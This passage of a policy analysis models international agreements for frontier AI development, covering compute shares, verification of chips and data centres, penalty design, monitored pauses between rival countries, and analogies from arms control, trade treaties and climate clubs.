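Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates this compute for five American developers in December 2025. The last column divides each developer's central estimate by the total for all five.

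| Developer | Compute used (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

The shares are close to the invented shares for A to E, but the ranges are wide. If the other four are held at their central estimates, Google DeepMind's share could be from 18% to 36%. If it stayed out and the others joined, nominal coverage would be between 0.64 and 0.82, and inspectors would have to verify between 44% and 56% of the members' capacity.

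The table also leaves out every Chinese developer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts the leading Chinese laboratories as frontier developers in principle, but so far covers only the largest American ones.

Developers often use chips that belong to someone else. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the compute they use from cloud companies. An inspector counting the chips Anthropic uses therefore needs to enter buildings that belong to Amazon or Google, and may not be allowed in if only Anthropic has signed the agreement.

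Renting also lets capacity move quickly between developers. In 2026 xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If nothing else had changed since December 2025, that contract would have raised Anthropic's share from 19% to 24% and halved SpaceXAI's to 5%. If only one of the two were a member, the contract would change coverage without anyone joining or leaving.

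Unequal growth has the same effect. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Suppose that A, the outsider in the example, quadruples its capacity in a year while the four members triple theirs. A's share rises from 30% to 36%. If inspectors can verify 55% of the members' capacity throughout, effective coverage falls from 0.385 to 0.35, and the mechanism is no longer worth joining.

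### How far behind Chinese developers are

China is much closer to the United States in model capability than in compute, so a mechanism could nearly ignore China only if compute were all that mattered. Epoch AI's estimate of China's share of compute, 5%, leaves out smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, but even double that share would be small. Finke assumes a seven-month American lead in models, which matches the average on Epoch AI's index from 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months over that period.

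Estimates for 2026 vary with the tests used. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only about two months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and some of them were not public. *How far behind are open models* also finds that public tests understate the gap between downloadable and closed models by almost a factor of two.

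Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, by contrast, concluded that the gap between the two countries had "effectively closed". It used ratings from Arena, a website where people vote on which of two answers they prefer. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 and Alibaba's 1,449, so voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58% of the time. People asking everyday questions may not notice a difference that matters a lot for writing software or attacking a network.

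The ranking can also change within weeks. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A rule that counted the developers of the five best models would have included Moonshot AI in July but not in September. Even in July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well below the newest frontier models at cyberattacks, so a mechanism concerned only with cyberattacks might have left Moonshot AI out.

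The gap had probably widened by late November. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the best American model scored 65 on a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model scored 47. The article put the lag at up to nine months, possibly because the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips elsewhere in Asia and American developers had made it harder to train rival models on the outputs of those developers' models (distillation).

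### Followers, open weights and secret projects

Whether a developer nine months behind belongs in the denominator depends on how long the mechanism is meant to restrain its members. That developer would stay behind if members only delayed each release by a month for safety tests, but would overtake them during a pause of several years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If China paused too but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

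A reasonable rule is to count every developer that could reach the present frontier before the agreement ends. For a long agreement, this includes countries with no frontier laboratory today. By the figures Finke uses, an outsider that had bought enough chips could build a frontier data centre in four to 12 months.

Suppose A to E are today's frontier, and followers who could catch up in time have capacity equal to 20% of the frontier's total. Counting these followers lowers nominal coverage from 0.70 to 0.58, and inspectors would have to verify 62% of the members' capacity instead of 51%.

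Open-weight models can be outside the mechanism even when their developer is inside it. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and publishing them lets anyone run the model. Users can then adapt it or remove its safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out. If the mechanism limits only training, a member that publishes weights still counts in full, since inspectors can check its next training run. If the mechanism also requires members to block dangerous uses, it can't cover the published models. If E publishes all its models and the analyst leaves out its 10% for this reason, nominal coverage falls to 0.60.

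Open-weight models from non-members also limit how long members can keep a dangerous ability behind safeguards. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The UK AI Security Institute found that two of them lagged by four and five months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months in 2025. Epoch AI later put a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind, so the gap has not shrunk steadily.

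Secret projects add to total capacity but are missing from the figures used to calculate coverage. If hidden capacity outside the mechanism equals a fraction h of known capacity, true coverage is c / (1 + h), where c is apparent coverage. When inspectors can verify 55% of the members' capacity, apparent coverage is 0.385, and a hidden project a little over 7% as large as known capacity brings true coverage below the threshold. Members can hide capacity too, in which case inspectors who have checked half of what a member declared have checked less than half of what it has.

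Smuggling gives some idea of how much compute a government could hide. Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips reached China in 2024 in breach of American export controls. Even if they were all H100s, 100,000 chips would be under 2% of the compute that the five American developers used at the end of 2025. Hiding 7% would take about 430,000 H100s, which is more compute than the data centre that Anthropic rented from xAI provides. A government might still manage to hide that much, and the hidden share could be much larger if the known frontier had stopped growing under an agreement.

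### What verification could rest on

The verified fraction depends on the rules as well as the inspectors. Inspectors only need to locate chips to verify a reporting rule, but they also need to know what the chips are doing to verify a limit on training. Suppose they can locate 80% of the members' chips and determine what 65% of those are being used for. Effective coverage in the example is then 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 under the reporting rule, but 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65 = 0.364 under the training limit. A strict mechanism can therefore have much lower effective coverage than a lenient one with the same members and inspectors.

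| Method | What it can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres | The capacity a member claims, and where it is | One company has published totals; compulsory declarations under a treaty are a proposal |
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Most makers issue serial numbers; an international register is a proposal |
| On-site inspection | Whether the chips in a building match the declaration | Possible with present technology; a proposal for AI treaties |
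| Location checks by signal delay | That a chip is within a certain distance of a known server | Proposal |
| Monitoring added to existing data centres | Agreed facts about how members use their chips | Proposal |
| Hardware guarantees | How a chip has run, and limits on how it can run | Proposal |
| Embedded evaluators | Whether a company follows its safety procedures | Anthropic has committed to it |

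OpenAI is the only frontier laboratory that has published its total computing capacity over time. Measured in electrical power, it was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts the last figure into 1.74 million H100-equivalents, using the power needs of each chip type and Nvidia's sales. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending gives 1.64 million. The similarity of the two estimates supports the total, but it doesn't establish where the chips are or what they are used for.

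A registry of AI chips would supply their locations. The forum post *OHGOOD* proposes an international registry of chips and their owners, with identifiers harder to remove than a serial number. Aarne and Petrie would also register chip factories and data centres, so that an inspector could follow a chip from the factory to its owner. The draft treaty to prevent superintelligence would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. Finding a larger undeclared cluster would then prove a violation, whatever its owner used it for.

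Inspectors could compare a register with what is in the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that physical inspections could start immediately if states granted access. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes checking a chip's location remotely by timing its reply to a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds or less, the chip must be within about 200 kilometres of the server. That is precise enough to identify the country, unless the server is near a border, but not the building.

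Establishing how chips are used is harder. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes monitoring equipment that inspectors could add to existing data centres, in principle using parts already on the market. Only facts that the parties had agreed to disclose would leave the data centre. The processors that Aarne and Petrie propose could also help establish how chips are used, but they would have to be built into new chips, so older chips would still need registration and inspection.

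Embedded evaluators, like those Anthropic has agreed to admit, can find out things that chips don't record, such as whether managers delayed a release after a failed safety test. But they would not find a data centre the company had hidden from most of its own staff.

Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, but that verifying others would need major investment. With serious effort, states could probably verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years. Until then, the first members of a strict mechanism would join at a lower effective coverage than the list of signatories suggests.

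### Deciding on beliefs about coverage

No organisation publishes effective coverage. Epoch AI estimates capacity, but nobody combines such estimates with membership and the verified fraction, so each developer acts on its own belief about coverage. The capacity estimates can themselves rest on rivals' guesses about one another. Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts, about 75% of OpenAI's capacity. Reported spending in 2025 suggests a ratio closer to 42%, although Anthropic may have grown late in the year or paid less for its chips.

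Ordinary uncertainty about effective coverage is enough to change a developer's decision to join. If nominal coverage is between 0.64 and 0.82 and inspectors can verify between 40% and 60% of it, effective coverage is between about 0.26 and 0.49. The joining margin then ranges from −0.083 to 0.106. Because that range includes zero, two careful developers could look at the same evidence and make opposite choices.

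One member's mistaken belief about verification can also make membership a loss for the others. Suppose inspectors can verify 55% of the members' capacity, so that B, C, D and E each gain 0.020 from membership. D wrongly believes the figure is 45% and leaves. Effective coverage drops from 0.385 to about 0.30, and the other three now lose 0.046 each by staying. They then have good reason to leave, even though they were right about verification.

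Overestimating coverage can keep developers in a mechanism they would otherwise leave. If inspectors can verify only half of the capacity but all four members think it is 60%, they stay, although each would do slightly better outside. The mechanism's own staff would therefore be tempted to overstate coverage, and developers would have reason to discount the staff's figures. An independent body would be more believable, especially if it published capacity, membership and verification separately, so that a developer could replace any figure it doubted with its own.

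Members may resist such disclosure because it would show rivals how much compute they have. But the body would not need to publish exact figures for each company. In the example, B, C, D and E would stay if they had convincing evidence that inspectors can verify at least 52% of the members' combined capacity.

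## Setting checks and penalties that honest developers will accept

A developer that joins a mechanism and cheats gets the same value from membership as one that joins and obeys the rules, so the mechanism needs penalties to make obeying the better choice.

### Comparing obedience with cheating

An honest member's payoff is V − C − pₕF, where pₕF is the expected loss from false sanctions. A member that secretly breaks the rules also gets V, and it avoids the compliance cost C. It makes an extra gain, G, from what the rules forbid, but it pays H to hide the violation and has a probability p_c of being sanctioned. Its payoff is V + G − H − p_c · F. Subtracting this from the honest payoff gives the following margin:

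following margin = (p_c − pₕ) · F − (G + C − H)

In the numerical example, G = 0.35, H = 0.10 and p_c = 0.50. Before sanctions, a member gains 0.35 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.45 by cheating. With F at 1.46, sanctions lower a cheating member's payoff by 0.73 on average and an honest member's by 0.0876. The difference of 0.642 is larger than the 0.45 gain from cheating, so obeying is better by 0.192.

V cancels out because honest and dishonest members both receive it. Wider coverage therefore makes joining more attractive without making members more honest. It may make them less honest, since a secret advance is probably worth most when none of a developer's rivals are advancing.

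### The range of workable fines

Setting each margin to zero and solving for F gives the lowest penalty that deters cheats and the highest that honest developers will accept:

(G + C − H) / (p_c − pₕ) < F < (V − C) / pₕ

With the example's values, the lower limit is 0.45 / 0.44 = 1.023 and the upper limit is 0.28 / 0.06 = 4.667.

At F = 1.46, the two margins are equal, so honest membership beats cheating and staying outside by the same amount. Cheating is worth 0.73 before the sanction, and the expected sanction is also 0.73, so a developer that cheats gets zero, the same as it would get outside. A heavier penalty would raise the following margin and lower the joining margin, and a lighter one would do the reverse, so 1.46 makes the smaller margin as large as possible.

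The upper limit assumes that developers care only about average outcomes. For a developer that weighs a net loss three times as heavily as a gain, the workable range of penalties shrinks to between about 0.87 and 1.74. A good outside option, O₀, also lowers the upper limit, which becomes (V − C − O₀) / pₕ. If O₀ is 0.12, the limit is 2.67. If O₀ is 0.30, no penalty works, because the developer would stay out even if the mechanism never fined anyone.

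The range also closes if coverage is too low. The coverage threshold of 0.360 is for a penalty of 1.46. Cutting the penalty to 1.023, the lowest level that still deters cheating, reduces the expected loss from false sanctions and lowers the threshold to about 0.327. Below that coverage, any penalty heavy enough to deter cheating keeps honest developers out.

Frequent mistakes have the same effect. If inspectors wrongly sanction 20% of honest members, the lower limit rises to 0.45 / 0.30 = 1.5 and the upper limit falls to 0.28 / 0.20 = 1.4. More generally, some penalty works only if:

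pₕ / p_c < (V − C) / (V + G − H)

The right-hand side is 0.28 / 0.73, or about 0.38, so an honest member's risk of a sanction must be less than 38% of a cheating member's. Halving both risks leaves their ratio unchanged and doubles both limits. Heavier penalties can therefore make up for infrequent inspections, but not for inaccurate ones.

### Heavier fines, better detection and fewer errors

A designer who wants more obedience can change the penalty, the chance of catching a cheat, or the error rate.

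| Change | Following margin | Joining margin | Workable penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 0.192 | 1.02–4.67 |
| Penalty up 50%, to 2.19 | 0.514 | 0.149 | 1.02–4.67 |
| Chance of sanctioning a cheat up 50%, to 0.75 | 0.557 | 0.192 | 0.65–4.67 |
| False sanctions down 50%, to 0.03 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.96–9.33 |

Raising the penalty is probably the cheapest change, but it is the only one that discourages honest developers from joining. Better detection increases compliance the most. Reducing errors improves both participation and compliance, though only slightly when errors are already rare.

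In practice, it is hard to catch more cheats without also sanctioning more honest members. Suppose inspectors start to accept weaker evidence, so that they sanction 70% of cheats instead of 50%, but also 16% of honest members instead of 6%. The margin for following the rules rises to 0.338, and the margin for joining falls to 0.046. A lower standard of proof is likely to have this side effect, but new sensors or better access to data centres might help inspectors catch more cheats without it.

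Catching a cheat also achieves little if nobody acts on the finding. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States tends to overlook violations to protect the arms control process. If inspectors detect 80% of cheating and the penalty is 1.46, governments would have to punish at least 46% of the cases they learn about, or cheating would still be worthwhile.

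The designer can also write rules that reduce the gain from cheating. Aarne and Petrie suggest comparing possible agreements by how much the first country to defect would improve its chance of winning the race. Halving G in the numerical example lowers the minimum penalty from 1.02 to 0.63 and doesn't change the maximum.

### When the penalty is a renewed race

Because no court can fine a great power, the main penalty for cheating on a pause in AI development between two countries is that the other country starts racing again. This penalty works only if the other country discovers the cheating in time. Gan calculates how much monitoring such a pause needs and whether the two countries would pay for it.

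One country leads the other by six months, and they consider pausing for 36 months. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

To calculate these payoffs, Gan assigns a value of 1 to survival and 4 to strategic control. The countries split the 4 equally unless only one advances, in which case that country gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A country that advances undetected while the other pauses has an 80% chance of receiving 5, so its expected payoff is 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.

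Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, a country that discovers cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 if it resumes development and 0.6 if it keeps waiting. It would resume, so its threat to do so is credible.

A developer that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival finds out too late and 1.0 if its rival finds out in time, while an honest developer gets 2.5. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%.

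Gan assumes that discoveries of cheating arrive at random, at an average rate of m a month while someone is cheating. The chance of at least one discovery within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32% when mw = 0.383. At the start of the pause, a cheating follower would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader. Deterring it therefore requires at least 0.383 / 12 = 0.0319 discoveries a month, or one every 31 months on average.

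Monitoring that produces m findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept more than 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556 findings a month. That much monitoring deters cheating only if the rival has at least 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months to respond. Gan calls this the critical window.

The time available shrinks during the pause, because computing power keeps doubling every six months.

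| Month of the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Findings a month needed to deter it | Payoff of pausing, after monitoring costs | Highest acceptable chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 | 43% |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 | 33% |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 | 20% |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 | 3% |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 | None |

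The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring enough to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical catch-up time would be 3.45 months and cooperation would be possible through month 31.8. By then the pause has so little time left that a developer that cheated could not catch up before its scheduled end, and the model no longer applies. If monitoring cost twice as much, the pause could not begin.

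The last column adds false alarms, which Gan's model leaves out. It is calculated on the assumption that a false alarm restarts the race and is equally likely whether or not anyone is cheating. The required monitoring then stays the same, but each percentage point of false-alarm risk lowers the value of the pause by 0.015. At the start, the countries could accept a risk of up to 43%. By month 18, a risk of 3% would cancel almost all their remaining gain from cooperating, so inspectors would have to become more accurate as the pause went on.

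At the minimum level of monitoring that deters cheating, a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of success. Reducing that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would take 0.192 findings a month, which would lower each country's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from pausing. A government that doubts its rival will act rationally might insist on that much monitoring and then find no agreement worth joining.

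Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium after both countries accept monitoring. A country that expects its rival to cheat gets 1.0 by racing. It gets 1.0 by pausing if it discovers the cheating in time, and 0.6 if it doesn't. Monitoring can therefore support a pause between countries that expect each other to comply, but it does not create that expectation.

The dates depend heavily on these illustrative payoffs. When Gan replaces the assumed catastrophe risks with those of the scenario behind the model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. The leader would then rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by racing, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower at first. Safety research during the pause gradually makes racing less dangerous, and cooperation becomes possible at month 6.1 and remains possible until month 10.4. In a milder version, with a 28% risk from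 racing, cooperation is possible only through month 0.1.

The model also counts being overtaken temporarily as a strategic defeat. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level of AI first. If only the final result mattered, the follower would gain much less from cheating.

More evenly matched countries have less time to respond. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring. Under Gan's main cost assumption, such a pair could not start a pause, but at half that cost they could. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research, and verifying that they do it, makes the pause safer in the main example and extends cooperation to month 25.5.

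*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a different time limit. Developers may learn to produce dangerous capabilities with less computing power, which would let more actors violate an agreement using smaller, less visible clusters. A policy reaches its "enforcement breaking point" when the computing power needed falls so low that the policy stops working. Similarly, in the example with fines, no penalty can both deter cheats and attract honest developers once the chance of sanctioning a cheat drops below about 16%.

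### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Gan's monitoring cost covers resources such as staff and equipment, but not the risk that inspections will expose secrets. Even if someone else pays for inspections, a country may refuse them to protect its secrets.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a state that might arm and a rival that wants to monitor it. The monitoring has to reveal enough for the rival to trust that the state is complying, but not so much that the rival would do better to break the agreement and use what it has learned in a war or a renewed arms race. No agreement is possible if even the least monitoring needed for trust reveals too much. If inspections revealed only whether the state was complying, some agreement would always be possible in this model, however tempting it was to cheat.

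Coe and Vaynman's leading case is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also handled Saddam Hussein's personal security, and inspectors wanted to search the presidential palaces where he lived. Meanwhile, the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide. Similarly, an AI developer that turned inspectors away might be hiding a forbidden training run or only protecting its research.

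Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have shown how poorly prepared it was. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. They regarded small violations as unimportant, but some ships were well over the limits. According to *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), two American aircraft carriers weighed close to 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000, and the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations.

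AI resembles the aircraft of that period more than the battleships. Governments could not agree to limit air forces partly because a factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Similarly, a data centre can train a forbidden model on the same chips that serve customers. Inspectors who look closely enough to distinguish forbidden training from permitted work may also see model weights, unpublished training methods and the work of military clients.

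In the numerical example, suppose that better access for inspectors raises the chance of sanctioning a cheat from 0.50 to 0.75 but exposes 0.20 worth of each member's secrets. Honest members and cheats both bear this loss, so it cancels out of the margin for following the rules, which rises to 0.557. The margin for joining, however, falls from 0.192 to −0.008, so developers would not join, even though they would follow the rules if they did.

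Designers can sometimes get the assurance they need from a narrower inspection. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting any Soviet missile facility at any time, as part of a treaty to eliminate land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept such inspections of their own facilities either. The two sides later agreed on limited inspections, including a sensor at one factory that would show whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Monitoring equipment that reports only agreed facts about a data centre would apply the same principle to AI.

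Coe and Vaynman also suggest giving access to a neutral third party that reports only whether a state has complied. Both sides would have to believe that the third party was impartial and that the other side had not infiltrated it, which may be hard after Iraq.

### Strict rules and wide membership

Stricter rules raise both the cost of compliance, C, and the gain from cheating, G. If both double in the numerical example, to 0.40 and 0.70, the minimum penalty rises to 2.27 and the maximum falls to 1.33. The minimum now exceeds the maximum, so no penalty works until coverage reaches 0.67, up from 0.327. But if the stricter rules also double the value of membership, ΔV, because members are safer or lose less to rivals, the necessary coverage is only 0.34. A designer should consider how much each additional duty adds to the value of membership as well as what it costs.

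Many scholars of international law have argued that heavy penalties are unnecessary. They say that countries mostly keep their treaties and that violations usually come from vague wording or a lack of administrative capacity, so help and discussion work better than punishment. Downs and colleagues agree that countries generally comply, but they think this is because most treaties require little. They compare relying on this record to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes without considering how hard the music was.

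They measure a treaty's "depth" by how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done anyway. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and punish any violation by abandoning the treaty. Abandoning it for two periods is enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5%. Even abandoning it permanently can sustain a cut of only about 37%, because deeper cuts raise the temptation to cheat faster than they raise the treaty's benefits.

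From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were at least three times the legal limit. A new agreement then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks. Ports could detain ships that lacked the right certificate, which cost the owner around $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. The new rule was easier to check, and the penalty was large enough to matter. An AI mechanism might similarly work better with a rule about equipment that inspectors can see than with one about conduct they have to infer.

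The historical evidence is mixed. Several arms treaties at the end of the Cold War required deep cuts with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the cuts may look deeper than they were, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have disarmed anyway.

If deep agreements need heavy penalties, one option is to admit only countries that will rarely want to cheat. Downs and colleagues raise this possibility but leave open whether strictness and wide membership conflict. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that the two conflict only when every member has to adopt the same policy, because a reluctant country then lowers the common standard for everyone. If countries can accept different limits, the reluctant one can make a small cut while the others make large ones.

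In Gilligan's example, five countries pollute a shared resource. Without a treaty, four of them emit 1 unit each and the fifth emits 2, for a total of 6. Country 1 proposes the terms.

| | Emissions if all five join | Emissions if the fifth is excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Countries 2, 3 and 4, each | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Country 5 | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Total | 2.18 | 3.47 |

Including the reluctant country leads countries 2, 3 and 4 to cut more. They benefit from its cuts, so country 1 can ask more of them before they refuse.

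The result depends on the assumption in Gilligan's model that a treaty takes effect only if every invited country accepts it, so refusing only prolongs the negotiations. The fifth country would prefer to stay out while the other four cooperated, because its payoff would be −0.55 outside and −0.74 inside. Setting different limits for different members can remove the conflict between strict limits and broad membership, but it doesn't remove free-riding.

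Only some AI rules can be tailored to each member. A mechanism could give each developer its own cap on training compute, but a complete freeze is the same for everyone, and a common safety test loses much of its point if some members face an easier one. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, describe a choice between two kinds of waste, since identical terms ignore differences in compliance costs and tailored terms multiply the bargaining required. With only a handful of frontier developers, the extra bargaining may be manageable. The greater difficulty is that one developer's model might be enough to cause a catastrophe, so a lenient limit for a reluctant developer could undo much of what the others achieve. In Gilligan's example, by contrast, each unit of pollution does separate harm.

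A mechanism can also begin with light duties and tighten them later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* recommends starting with transparency and confidence-building, because arms control has usually developed that way and governments are not yet ready for a full agreement. Research on trade gives this approach some support. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that large groups struggle to agree on deep cooperation in their first agreement because their preferences differ, but they expect no trade-off between size and depth in follow-up agreements. Penalties would have to rise as the duties tighten. In the numerical example, a penalty of 1.46 deters cheating under the original rules, but if C and G double and the penalty stays the same, members would gain 0.36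 by cheating.

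## Adding rewards for members and restrictions on outsiders

A mechanism with accurate inspectors and well-chosen fines can still have a negative joining margin. The designer can then pay developers to join, reserve benefits for members, or make staying outside less attractive. A government can also compel developers in its territory to join. Each of these measures changes a different term of the margin.

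| Lever | Effect on the margin | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of fixed value to each member | Raises V₀ | Time on a shared computing cluster |
| Benefit that grows with coverage | Raises ΔV | One safety approval that every member country accepts |
| Payment towards compliance | Lowers C | A fund that pays for inspections |
| Restriction by a few key suppliers | Lowers O₀ | Chip-making countries refuse to sell to outsiders |
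| Restriction by every member | Lowers ω | Members close their own markets to outsiders |
| Compulsion | Lowers O₀, possibly to zero or below | A licence to train models that requires membership |

In the numerical example with an outside payoff of 0.30, the margin at a coverage of 0.60 is −0.108 and the threshold is 0.735. A payment worth 0.20 to each member raises the margin to 0.092 and lowers the threshold to 0.485. If members instead impose a restriction that lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.20 once everyone else has joined, and by proportionally less before then, the margin rises only to 0.012 and the threshold falls only to 0.588. The difference between the two measures is greatest when coverage is low. At a coverage of 0.10, the payment is still worth 0.20 to a member, but the restriction lowers an outsider's payoff by only 0.02.

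Payments to members are most expensive when every developer has joined, and by then restrictions cost nothing because no outsiders remain. A designer could therefore use payments to attract the first members and restrictions to bring in the last.

### Climate clubs

Economists have studied restrictions on outsiders most closely for climate treaties. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed that a group of countries agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff does not depend on the carbon content of the goods, because its purpose is to make countries join. A duty on carbon content would put little pressure on the United States to clean up its coal-fired power stations, for instance, because the country exports less than 1% of its electricity.

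Nordhaus modeled 15 regions, estimating what each would pay to cut emissions, how much climate damage it would avoid, and how tariffs would affect its income. A club counted as stable only if no region or group of regions could gain by joining or leaving. He tested 44 versions, combining carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton with tariffs from 0% to 10%.

Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $12.50 and $25, a 3% tariff was enough to achieve all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50 a 5% tariff achieved nearly all of them. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff. With medium tariffs, a $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than a $50 target, because most regions preferred paying the tariff to joining.

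In one example of how the tariff changes a country's decision, the carbon price is $25, the other high-income countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| Tariff on outsiders | US payoff if it joins | US payoff if it stays out | Joining margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

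The tariff improves the margin by $52.3 billion. Of this, $15.6 billion is the harm the United States avoids by not being an outsider, and $36.7 billion is what it gains by charging tariffs on the countries still outside. At this stage, the tariff therefore works mainly as a reward for members. That reward disappears as the remaining countries join, although by then more countries would be charging tariffs on any country that stayed out.

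High carbon prices are hard to enforce because raising the price makes joining the club more expensive, while the tariff penalty for staying out remains about the same. A country that bears a tenth of the world's climate damage would choose a price of $2.50 for itself when the efficient price is $25, and $10 when the efficient price is $100, so meeting the higher target costs it far more. An AI mechanism would face the same problem, since a restriction that persuades developers to accept safety tests may be much too weak to make them accept a pause.

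Nordhaus left payments between members out of the model because they can make a coalition unstable. Suppose three regions gain 300 by cooperating and split it equally, and any two of them can change the agreement. Two regions could propose to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third could then offer one of them more than 110, and the bargaining could continue indefinitely. An AI mechanism that pays its members would need a payment rule that a majority could not easily change.

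The model also leaves out climate damage that rises suddenly past a catastrophic threshold, which Nordhaus says would raise a different set of problems. This omission limits the model's use for frontier AI. A club that brings in 13 of 15 regions succeeds at reducing emissions, but if the aim is to prevent anyone from building a particular AI system, one of the two remaining regions could still build it.

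### When outsiders retaliate

Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate with tariffs, and proposed changing trade law to forbid such retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, argue that a promise not to retaliate is not credible, because a country refrains from imposing tariffs only if it expects others to refrain too.

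In their model, N identical countries decide whether to join an agreement whose members contribute to a public good and put tariffs on everyone else. If outsiders can retaliate, a country gains from joining only if the number of other members is greater than:

(N − 1)/2 + g/2t

Here g is what a country saves by not contributing, and t is what it gains from free trade with one other country instead of a tariff war. The second term is always positive, so a country gains from joining only once more than half of the others have joined. A country that thinks each of the others has a 50% chance of joining will stay out. If g is greater than t(N − 1), a country does better by staying out no matter how many others have joined.

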